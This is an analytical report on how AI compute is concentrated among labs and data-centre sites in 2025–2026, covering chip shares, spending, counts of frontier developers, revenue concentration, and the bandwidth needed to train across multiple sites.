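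OpenAI's share of all chips sold rose by either method of estimation, but the increase is much smaller when estimated from its cloud spending than from its power figures. The power figures imply an increase from 5.6% to 8.7%. The spending-based estimates imply an increase from 7.3% to 8.2%, with 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they come directly from OpenAI and need fewer assumptions.

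OpenAI's gain also looks smaller when measured from the end of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e then. That was about 6.4% of the world's stock, though the true share may be lower because the 2023 sales data omit several chipmakers. Over the next two years, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold, while the world's stock grew about 12-fold. OpenAI's share slipped in 2024, even though its computing power almost quadrupled, so all of the net gain in share came in 2025.

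A developer's share of the world's AI compute can stay almost flat while the largest site's share jumps, as happened with SpaceXAI. SpaceX doubled Colossus 2 in June 2026, making it the largest site, while renting Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that this left SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million H100e in the middle of the year, before subtracting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2. That is about 3% of all chips sold by then, much the same as SpaceXAI's share at the end of 2025.

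### Spending and computing power

There is no complete set of estimates for the labs' computing power in 2026, but there is good evidence on their spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, November) estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

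Comparing the growth in both labs' spending with the growth in world chip output, which has been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doesn't show how much their shares have changed, because the price of computing power also changes. You notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If rental prices fell accordingly, a lab that spent four times as much would get 5.2 times the computing power. But rental prices rose in 2026, and by May an hour on a GPU cost about 30% more than at the start of the year. At those prices, four times the money buys only about 3.1 times the computing power.

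Labs can also pay more to get compute quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, which would be about half of its compute spending. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explain in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic buys short-term capacity, which costs more than capacity under a long-term contract, when demand exceeds its long-term supply.

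Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year contracts in August 2025. A lab paying the SpaceX price gets about a third as much computing power for its money, so its spending can rise much faster than its computing power.

Comparing two labs' budgets is a misleading way to compare their computing power, for similar reasons. In 2025, Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI but had 68% as much computing power at the end of the year, by the median estimates. Annual spending also covers a full year of use, while a fleet estimate describes a single date, so a lab that doubles its fleet in December will report almost none of the extra cost that year.

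Future commitments are an even worse guide to present capacity. Anthropic disclosed commitments of between $542 billion and $567 billion when it filed to go public (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Many of the contracts had not begun, and some run for 20 years. Other capacity could disappear quickly. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and those agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

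Power figures are more useful here. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, gives Anthropic's capacity as 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 gigawatts in 2026. If Anthropic reaches that level, its power capacity will have grown 3.6-fold in a year, and its computing power probably by more, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The world's stock of computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Anthropic's share of that stock has therefore very likely risen in 2026, though by less than its spending alone would suggest.

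### Concentrated ownership

Ownership of AI chips is much more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter. Part of the increase may come from the data omitting Google's TPUs from before 2023. Those chips would have been a larger share of the total in early 2024 than at the end of 2025.

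No public register lists who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing each manufacturer's sales among its customers. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates and checks the result against the companies' capital spending. The five hyperscalers have a larger share of the world's compute than of Nvidia's sales, mainly because Google and Amazon also design their own chips, all of which Epoch AI counts as theirs.

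OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership figures, even though they used about 18% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025 under the three-month assumption. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes chips that a lab rents to the cloud company. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*), but it spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter alone.

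Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out chips, supply their own AI labs and run AI features in their other products. The hyperscalers' share of the world's AI chips could therefore grow while the largest training cluster's share either rises or falls, depending on who uses the chips. Epoch AI cannot tell which of these three uses is the largest.

Companies that own more AI chips don't always have larger sites. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but its biggest site in the November 2026 list had 637,000. SpaceX owned less than 3% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, and six months later it had the largest AI data center in the world.

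## Whether fewer organisations are training frontier models

The leading labs' share of the world's compute is growing, but there is much weaker evidence that the number of frontier developers is falling. By the end of 2024, at least 12 developers had trained a model using at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. By the middle of 2025, only five met that threshold, mainly because xAI had raised it by completing a run about nine times as large as any known before. Nobody outside the labs can make a reliable count for 2026. Revenue is quickly concentrating in two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

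### Counting developers near the largest run

A model is often counted as frontier if its training used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) applied this test to Epoch AI's database of notable models, those that set records, attracted many citations or users, or cost a lot to train. It found 7 models near the frontier in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. It left out 2024 because the database looked incomplete.

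One developer can release several such models in a year, so there are probably fewer developers than models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI published a list of 33 models, from 12 developers, that had each probably taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Sorting the models by release date gives a rough count of developers over time.

| Date | Largest known run | A tenth of that run | Developers with a model above that line |
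|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ | At least 3: Google, Inflection, OpenAI |
| End of 2024 | Still Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5 × 10²⁴ | At least 12: the same three plus Alibaba, Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, xAI and Z.ai |
| Mid-2025 | xAI's Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 5: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |

The first two counts are minimums because the list leaves out models between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. (Alibaba is in the table because Epoch AI separately gives 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one of its models.)

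Seven developers dropped out of the count in 2025, but most of them kept training models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Nvidia and Z.ai all released notable models that year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. These four dropped out because xAI's Grok-3 raised the threshold, which is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Without Grok-3, the largest run on the list would have been Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and nine developers would have had a model above the threshold. Inflection is the clearest case of a developer leaving the frontier, since Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

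The drop in 2023 may have had the same cause. No model from 2022 had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and then Google trained one with five times that much. A narrower test avoids some of this problem. Kumar and Manning counted only the models within about a factor of three of the largest and found 3, 4, 5 and 5 for the years 2020 to 2023, so the number did not decline.

The count of five for mid-2025 is also uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 exceeds the threshold by 39%, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth by 13% and Gemini 1.0 Ultra by 9%. Behemoth was still in training at the time, and Epoch AI labels its figures for Anthropic's two qualifying models speculative. For many models, Epoch AI had to infer the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors of that size could remove several developers from the count or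 add a few.

Projections of these counts depend heavily on what the forecasters assume about consolidation. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest between 2025 and 2028. Their main assumption is the share of each year's training compute that goes into the largest model. If that share is *s*, if models within a factor of ten of the largest take 90% of all training compute, and if a typical one is about 0.32 times as large as the largest, then:

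*number of models near the frontier ≈ 0.9 ÷ (0.32 × s)*

A share of 50% gives five or six models, and a share of 5% gives 56. Kumar and Manning sampled values between these limits and favoured the lower ones because they expected more developers to reach the frontier, citing xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers. Their forecast assumes that consolidation won't happen, so it can't be used as evidence against consolidation.

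The past values of *s* are more informative. If fewer and fewer developers were doing most of the training, the largest model's share of the total should have risen, but it shows no upward trend. It was 46% in 2020, 15% in 2022, 37% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covers a longer period. Since 2010, the median year has had three models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and the number has grown by about 11% a year. The trend is so weak that Epoch AI considered three a reasonable prediction for any given year. Its scenarios for 2030 have 3, 11 and 56 models near the frontier. In the scenario with three, only one or two developers keep investing at the scale of the largest clusters.

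### Missing data on recent models

Counts based on training compute have become less reliable because developers publish less about it. Epoch AI recorded 70 notable models for 2023 that involved a new training run, but had compute estimates for only 44. The number of models with estimates has declined slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thinks this decline is mostly due to missing data, partly because an older copy of its database had a similar decline that began even earlier. Models can also take years to collect the citations that qualify them as notable. This delay is less of a problem near the frontier, because a very expensive model qualifies as soon as it comes out.

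The missing compute figures matter most for frontier models. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and computing resources were one of the major gaps in disclosure.

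Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth has continued, the largest run by December 2026 would be almost ten times the size of Grok 4's, and Grok 4 would barely pass the test. Without knowing the size of the largest run, nobody can work out the threshold or which organisations meet it.

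The size of each developer's fleet is a possible substitute. By median estimates, the five leading American labs each had at least a third as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, so at least five organisations had enough chips to train near the frontier. The true number was probably higher, because Microsoft and Amazon may each have had a tenth of OpenAI's fleet, or about 174,000 H100e, for their own AI labs, and a few Chinese companies may have had as much. This method counts organisations that could have trained such a model, and some of them may have used their chips for other things.

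Stanford HAI concludes that frontier systems are "increasingly concentrated among a small number of organizations", but its counts of models give only weak support for this. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 44%, which is only slightly more than the share of about 42% released by the three most prolific developers from 2014 to 2025. The counts also give small and huge models equal weight, so a company that releases many versions looks more dominant than one that puts all its compute into a single model.

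### Why high costs favour a few developers

In 2023, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than several. Developing a model costs the same however many people use it. The developer with the most customers can therefore spread that cost most thinly:

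*average cost = F/q + c*

Here *F* is the cost of developing the model, *q* is the number of units of work it does for customers, and *c* is the cost of serving one more unit. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion on development and can serve a unit for $1. A lab that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $2 per unit, while one that sells 2 billion has an average cost of $6. At a price of $3, the first earns a profit of $10 billion and the second loses $6 billion. The first can then spend more on its next model, while the second must find investors to cover its losses or fall behind.

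*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Those figures cover single training runs, and developers spend much more on the work leading up to them. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. This included experiments, generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released. A company trying to match that budget would need very large revenues or investors willing to wait a long time for a return.

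Clusters have also become more expensive. The first phase of Colossus 1, where xAI trained Grok-3, cost an estimated $4 billion. The New Carlisle data center, with about 700,000 H100e, cost about $35 billion. But a lab doesn't have to recover a cluster's whole cost from one model, because it can use the chips for other work afterwards. A lab can also rent chips instead of buying them, which lowers the cost of entering the field, though someone still has to guarantee the payments.

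The high cost of running AI models weakens the argument for natural monopoly. If serving a unit cost $10 instead of $1 in the example above, the average costs would be $11 and $15, and the smaller lab's disadvantage would shrink from threefold to 1.4-fold. A shortage of chips can also stop the leader from taking all the customers it could win. Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had to limit customers' use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put growth in demand for AI output at about tenfold a year and growth in supply at three- to fourfold. In those conditions, a rival with spare chips can find customers even if its costs are higher.

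So far, customers have paid for only part of the cost of new models. Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai spent two to three times their revenue in the periods covered by Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, and compute was more than half of the spending at all three. Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was a $5.2 billion loss on $4.5 billion of revenue, before items such as interest and tax. Investors covered the difference, and they can keep a smaller lab going for years or force it out quickly by withdrawing their funding.

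### How followers stay close

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so a developer can stay close to the frontier without matching the leader's budget. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training more slowly, by an estimated factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

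Open-weight models are a good test of how well followers keep up, since many of the strongest come from Chinese companies with far less compute than the American labs. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's overall capabilities index. This gap was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and slightly wider than in October 2025. The gap in hacking skills was larger, at six to seven months in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking.

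A lag can be converted into an approximate saving in training compute. If the leader's largest run grows by a factor *g* each year, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *a* each year, then a follower that is *L* years behind needs:

*follower's compute = leader's compute ÷ (g × a)^L*

With *g* at 5, *a* between 1.8 and 5.3, and a lag of four months, the follower still needs between a third and a half of the leader's compute. By this estimate, any developer within four months of the leader would easily pass the factor-of-ten test.

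Some labs that follow the leaders seem to manage with far less spending on compute. Denain and Wu report that Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to mid-2025, and MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025. OpenAI's 2024 spending was 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's. Waiting a few months can't explain a gap that large.

Denain and Wu suggest that followers save money by skipping most of the experiments. The leader has to test many ideas to find the few that work at scale. Followers can learn which ones worked from publications and rumours, study how the leader's models behave, or train on their outputs. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train its own.

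If followers skip experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share was larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was about the same. MiniMax's result also depends on an uncertain estimate for its video model, and excluding that model brings its share close to OpenAI's. With only three companies to compare, Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

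Cheap imitation keeps more companies close behind frontier developers and gives those developers less time to earn back what they spent. If an open-weight model will match a new release within four months, the developer soon needs another expensive model. This could push out a lab that can afford one frontier model but not a steady series of them. A follower that depends on copying may have an excellent model without needing anything like the largest cluster, so it should not be counted as a frontier developer here.

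### Two companies with most of the revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI now earn far more than any other company whose main business is developing models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year and $6.5 billion a year before that. Every other dedicated developer was below $1 billion in the latest figures You and Bye had. The two companies earn 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. Their share of the whole market is lower, because that group excludes Google and Meta. It would be around 60%, based on an estimate cited by You and Bye that the entire generative AI industry was earning $175 billion a year in June.

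Both labs are spending these revenues on compute. Anthropic signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, and both labs' compute spending is growing faster than the world's chip supply. This is the strongest evidence for consolidation in the sense of a few leading labs holding a growing share of compute.

It doesn't show that one lab is pulling away from the rest. OpenAI's share of its combined revenue with Anthropic fell from about 85% at the start of 2025 to less than 40% by August 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion. The true gap is smaller, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI from far behind, so the largest developer's advantage doesn't always grow. For the largest cluster, the biggest developer's share matters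 more than the two labs' combined share, and the biggest developer's share rises less when the second-largest company is growing fastest.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 didn't reduce the number of frontier developers, because SpaceX had no frontier lab of its own and xAI kept training models. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* describes xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary after the purchase. xAI also gained a parent company that could raise money for it on the stock market.

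Google and Meta can support a frontier lab in much the same way. In late 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg offered researchers enormous pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave on top of the chips it already owned, according to Epoch AI. It can pay for this from advertising, so its lab doesn't depend on selling access to models. Three of the five leading American labs belong to companies with other large businesses, so a lack of customers is less likely to force those three out.

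Among Chinese developers, Alibaba released 11 notable models in 2025, more than any company except OpenAI and Google, while DeepSeek released four and Moonshot and Z.ai three each, by Stanford HAI's count. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies, Chinese models' share of usage rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic?*, which cites Bloomberg. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily and may care more about price than most customers do, so these figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the wider market.

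Chinese AI firms earn much less than their popularity suggests. The six leading ones together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Evli estimates the revenue of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai at only around a billion dollars a year. Customers evidently pay a lot for the best closed models, even though these are only a few months ahead.

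Several Chinese developers are near the frontier in capability, but probably few are near it in compute. Excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, Chinese companies had about 0.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than half of OpenAI's fleet. At most four of them could each have had a tenth as much compute as OpenAI, and only if those four used nearly all of the country's chips.

### The rental of Colossus 1

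Anthropic's deal with SpaceX in May 2026 is the clearest example of compute moving to a leading lab. Anthropic rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. These were equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of the AI chips sold worldwide by then. Anthropic also rented part of Colossus 2, and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the two sites. Epoch AI notes that this is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025.

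SpaceX's IPO filing described the deal as a way to earn money from computing capacity it wasn't using, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other sites, which probably made the site less valuable for its own training. Anthropic was short of chips to serve its customers, and it could use Colossus 1 for that without connecting it to other sites.

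The next table gives a rough idea of the deal's effect by adding Colossus 1 to the estimates of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, when its largest site was New Carlisle, and keeping everything else the same.

| | Without Colossus 1 | With Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute | 1.19 million H100e | 1.49 million H100e |
| Anthropic's share of the world's chips | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| New Carlisle's part of Anthropic's compute | 39.5% | 31.5% |
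| New Carlisle's share of the world's chips | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Anthropic's share of the world's compute rises by a quarter but, as in the invented merger, its largest site is no bigger.

Whether the deal is consolidation depends on which companies count as the "leading few". The combined share of Anthropic and OpenAI rose, but that of the five leading American labs stayed the same, because the chips moved from one of the five to another. The 110,000 chips that Google agreed to rent from SpaceX also stay within the five.

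Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, said some observers were wrong to take the deal as a sign that xAI was giving up on its own models, because xAI was keeping the larger Colossus 2 for its own work. He later added that Anthropic had booked capacity there too. SpaceX gave up about half of the computing power its lab had used at the end of 2025, then more than replaced it in June by doubling Colossus 2, and the number of frontier developers stayed the same throughout.

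The chips could also return to SpaceX. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described the original arrangement as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. Under those terms, either company could have left by early November 2026. The two have since expanded the agreements, and the new terms don't allow either side to leave before April 2027, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic's larger share of the world's compute is therefore secure for a few months at a time, rather than the many years a company commits to with a new data center.

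The rentals at Colossus 2, the world's largest site, may have made the largest training cluster smaller. Epoch AI now lists a fourth user there, Reflection, a young American company that develops open-weight models, so the site provides chips to a new developer as well as to one of the leaders. As long as each of the four users has its own part of the site, none can train a model on all of it.

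## Whether a lab puts its chips in one place or many

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 14% of its compute at its largest site, while SpaceXAI had about 45%. Power supply and construction time limit how much compute a lab can put on one campus. Training a model across several campuses can get around those limits, and the largest cloud companies are building networks for that purpose.

### Site fractions in December 2025

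The table shows the capacity of each lab's largest site divided by the lab's total compute, using Epoch AI's estimates of both. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the lab's total.

| Developer | Total H100e | Largest site | Site's H100e | Site fraction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Abilene | 250,000 | 14% | 11–20% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google New Albany | 210,000 | 13% or less | 8–21% |
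| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 39% | 27–56% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 45% | 40–50% |

SpaceXAI had almost exactly as much compute at Colossus 1 as at Colossus 2. OpenAI also used Fairwater Atlanta, which had 370,000 H100e, but shared it with Microsoft, so OpenAI's site fraction could be as high as 21%. DeepMind's figure is a maximum because other parts of Google may have used some of New Albany. Meta is missing from the table because its Prometheus site was growing too quickly. Epoch AI's estimates for the site rose from 92,000 H100e in mid-October to 410,000 in mid-January, so Meta's fraction at the end of the year could have been from about 10% to 40%.

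OpenAI had the most compute of any lab, but it was much less concentrated than Anthropic or SpaceXAI. It had almost 50% more compute than Anthropic, but its largest site was only about half the size of New Carlisle. If OpenAI had put 39% of its compute in one place, that site would have had almost 690,000 H100e, or 3.4% of all the chips sold by then, compared with the actual record of 2.4%.

Data from four labs on one date can't establish that bigger labs generally spread their chips out more. The labs' largest sites differed in size by a factor of about two, while their totals differed by almost three, so dividing each lab's largest site by its total tends to give the biggest labs the smallest fractions. The labs' histories also affected how spread out their chips were. Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic, SpaceXAI's parent company had only two big sites, and OpenAI rented from several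 cloud companies.

The share of a lab's compute at its largest site can also change quickly. At the end of 2024, SpaceXAI had around 82% of its compute at Colossus 1. A year later, its largest site had 45%. By mid-2026, SpaceX had expanded Colossus 2 and rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so nearly all of SpaceXAI's remaining compute was at Colossus 2.

Anthropic's fraction, by contrast, has probably fallen. Its largest site, New Carlisle, had a little over 600 of Anthropic's 1,400 megawatts at the end of 2025, or about 44%. (The site's share of Anthropic's compute was lower because its Trainium2 chips are less efficient.) By November 2026, Epoch AI put the site at 1,037 megawatts. If Anthropic reaches the 5 gigawatts reported for 2026, New Carlisle will have about 21% of its power. Over the same period, New Carlisle's share of the world's chips fell from 2.4% to about 1.7%, even though Anthropic's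 share of the world's compute almost certainly rose.

OpenAI may have become slightly more concentrated. Abilene had about 1 million H100e in late November 2026. If OpenAI's total compute triples during the year, as its budget suggests, Abilene will have a little under 20% of the total.

### What limits a single site

Electricity is the main obstacle to putting more chips in one place. John Ketchum, chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said in 2024 that some sites could support a 1-gigawatt data center but 5 gigawatts would be difficult. A large site usually needs a grid connection, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Utilities are also reluctant to pay for power lines to a huge customer that might go bankrupt or need less electricity than it expected.

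Companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. SpaceX and Meta both used hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power to start up large data centers. Going beyond a gigawatt is harder because it may require a major gas pipeline, and in October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with that much off-grid generation. Developers have since become more ambitious. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest data centers proposed in the first half of the year planned to run entirely off the grid.

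Uptime Institute, which studies the data center industry, expects companies to build half of the proposed data centers over 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned power. Its report *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) therefore forecasts that data centers will use 25% of all the planned power. That is probably too low, since it counts completed sites that fall short of their plans as using no power.

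Building a data center takes less time than getting power for it from the grid. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. Colossus 2 had no running chips in February 2025, and 16 months later it had 1.1 million H100e. But if the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows more than sixfold in two years, so a site designed to hold 6% of today's stock would open with about 1% of the stock at that time. Owners can reduce the delay by opening a site in phases, as SpaceX did.

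### Why computing capacity grows faster than power

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, which implies that computing power per watt at the record sites rose by about 40% a year.

Newer chips explain most of this difference, since Nvidia's GB200s provide about 75% more computing capacity per megawatt than H100s. Because chips differ this much, the largest site by power is not the largest by computing capacity. In November 2026, New Carlisle had about 10% more power than Colossus 2 but 26% less computing capacity.

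Chips' energy efficiency may not keep improving by 40% a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the efficiency of the chips used for AI training had improved by about 28% a year since 2010. Labs can also get more operations from each watt by training with less precise numbers, as Epoch AI notes, but those gains would not appear in H100e figures, which assume 8-bit numbers for every chip.

Better chips alone can't maintain a site's share. Suppose a site's power stays the same and its owner replaces all its chips every year with ones that are 28% more efficient. If world output grows 2.5-fold a year, the site still loses about half its share of output each year. To keep its share, it would have to roughly double its power annually. The largest site's power has grown slightly faster than that since 2024, but the largest site planned for 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would have only about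 2.2 times the power New Carlisle has now.

### How training across several sites works

Smaller blocks of power are easier to find. To gauge where electricity might be available, Epoch AI searched for gas power plants in the eastern United States that often stand idle. The largest had about 800 megawatts to spare, but 23 of them together had over 10 gigawatts. To train one model across such sites, a lab has to synchronize data centers hundreds of kilometres apart.

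AI models learn from data in large groups called batches. Each batch produces a gradient, a list of numbers indicating how to change each of the model's weights to reduce its errors. The simplest way to divide this work among sites is called data parallelism:

1. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. The lab splits the batch among the sites, giving larger sites more of the data.
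3. Each site computes a gradient from its own part of the batch.
4. The sites exchange their gradients and combine them into an average.
5. Every site makes the same update to its copy, and the next batch begins.

If site *i* processes *nᵢ* of the *n* examples in the batch and computes the gradient *gᵢ*, the update is:

*g = Σ (nᵢ ÷ n) × gᵢ*

*new weights = old weights − η × g*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of each step. Suppose one site processes 60% of a batch and gets a gradient of 2 for a certain weight, while another processes 40% and gets −1. The combined gradient is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. A single site would have computed the same gradient from the whole batch, so the distance between sites can slow training but doesn't make the model worse.

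Engineers also divide the model among the chips within each site. Some chips handle different layers, and others share the arithmetic of a single layer. These chips have to exchange data many times during each batch, so this part of the work is best kept on a fast local network. Even on such a network, the slowest messages largely determine how fast very large training jobs run, because the chips have to wait for one another, according to *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026). The paper describes a network that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters, with a design that can connect well over 100,000 GPUs.

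### The bandwidth it requires

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis asked how long it would take to exchange gradients for a model with 16 trillion weights. The sites form a ring, and the data goes around it twice, once to add up the gradients and once to give every site the total. With 8 bits for each number and one 51.2-terabit switch handling the traffic, the time is:

*2 × 16 trillion × 8 bits ÷ 51.2 trillion bits per second = 5 seconds*

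Epoch AI gives 4.9 seconds, probably because 16 trillion is a rounded figure. The time light takes to travel through the fiber adds very little, since two trips around an 11,000-kilometre loop of American data centers take 0.11 seconds.

At five seconds per update, a training run could make about 5 million updates in 300 days. If each batch had 60 million tokens (words or parts of words), the model would train on about 310 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, for a total of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is around 60 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run. A single 2024 switch would therefore be enough for runs far larger than any known today, provided the sites could keep computing while they exchanged gradients.

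Labs can also use many switches at once. Epoch AI expected that using 8 to 32 switches for each pair of data centers would be feasible, and that switches would become 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast each year. It therefore estimated that sites could exchange 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030, about 80 to 400 times the capacity of the single switch. At 4 petabits per second, sending the gradients would take 0.06 seconds, less than the delay caused by the distance between sites.

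Switches have so far improved at the low end of the expected rate. At an industry summit in October 2026, Meta presented a switch with a capacity of 102.4 terabits, double the capacity Epoch AI used two years earlier (Sunkad and Baldonado 2026, *OCP Summit 2026*).

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI designed a training run for a model with 72 trillion weights that would use 10 gigawatts across 23 sites. A 4,800-kilometer ring would connect the sites with links of 6 petabits per second. Each exchange of data between sites would take about 0.22 seconds and each batch about 4.8 seconds to process, so the exchanges would add at most 5 days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion cost of building the data centers.

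That result depends heavily on the size of the batches. Epoch AI assumed 1.1 billion tokens per batch, based on research into how large a batch can get before adding more data stops helping much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. With batches of that size, the 10-gigawatt run would need about 17 times as many updates, each taking 0.27 seconds to compute, and the exchanges could then take a total of 80 days instead of 5. Buying enough bandwidth to cut each exchange to about 0.025 seconds, close to the minimum set by the speed of light in fiber, would reduce the total to about 9 days.

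### What companies have built

Microsoft has the clearest plan for training across distant sites. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. The company laid 120,000 miles of fiber in the United States in a year and built a dedicated network for AI. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes its two Fairwater data centers as directly connected parts of an "AI superfactory". According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, the two sites are about 700 miles apart, so a signal takes at least 6 milliseconds to travel between them.

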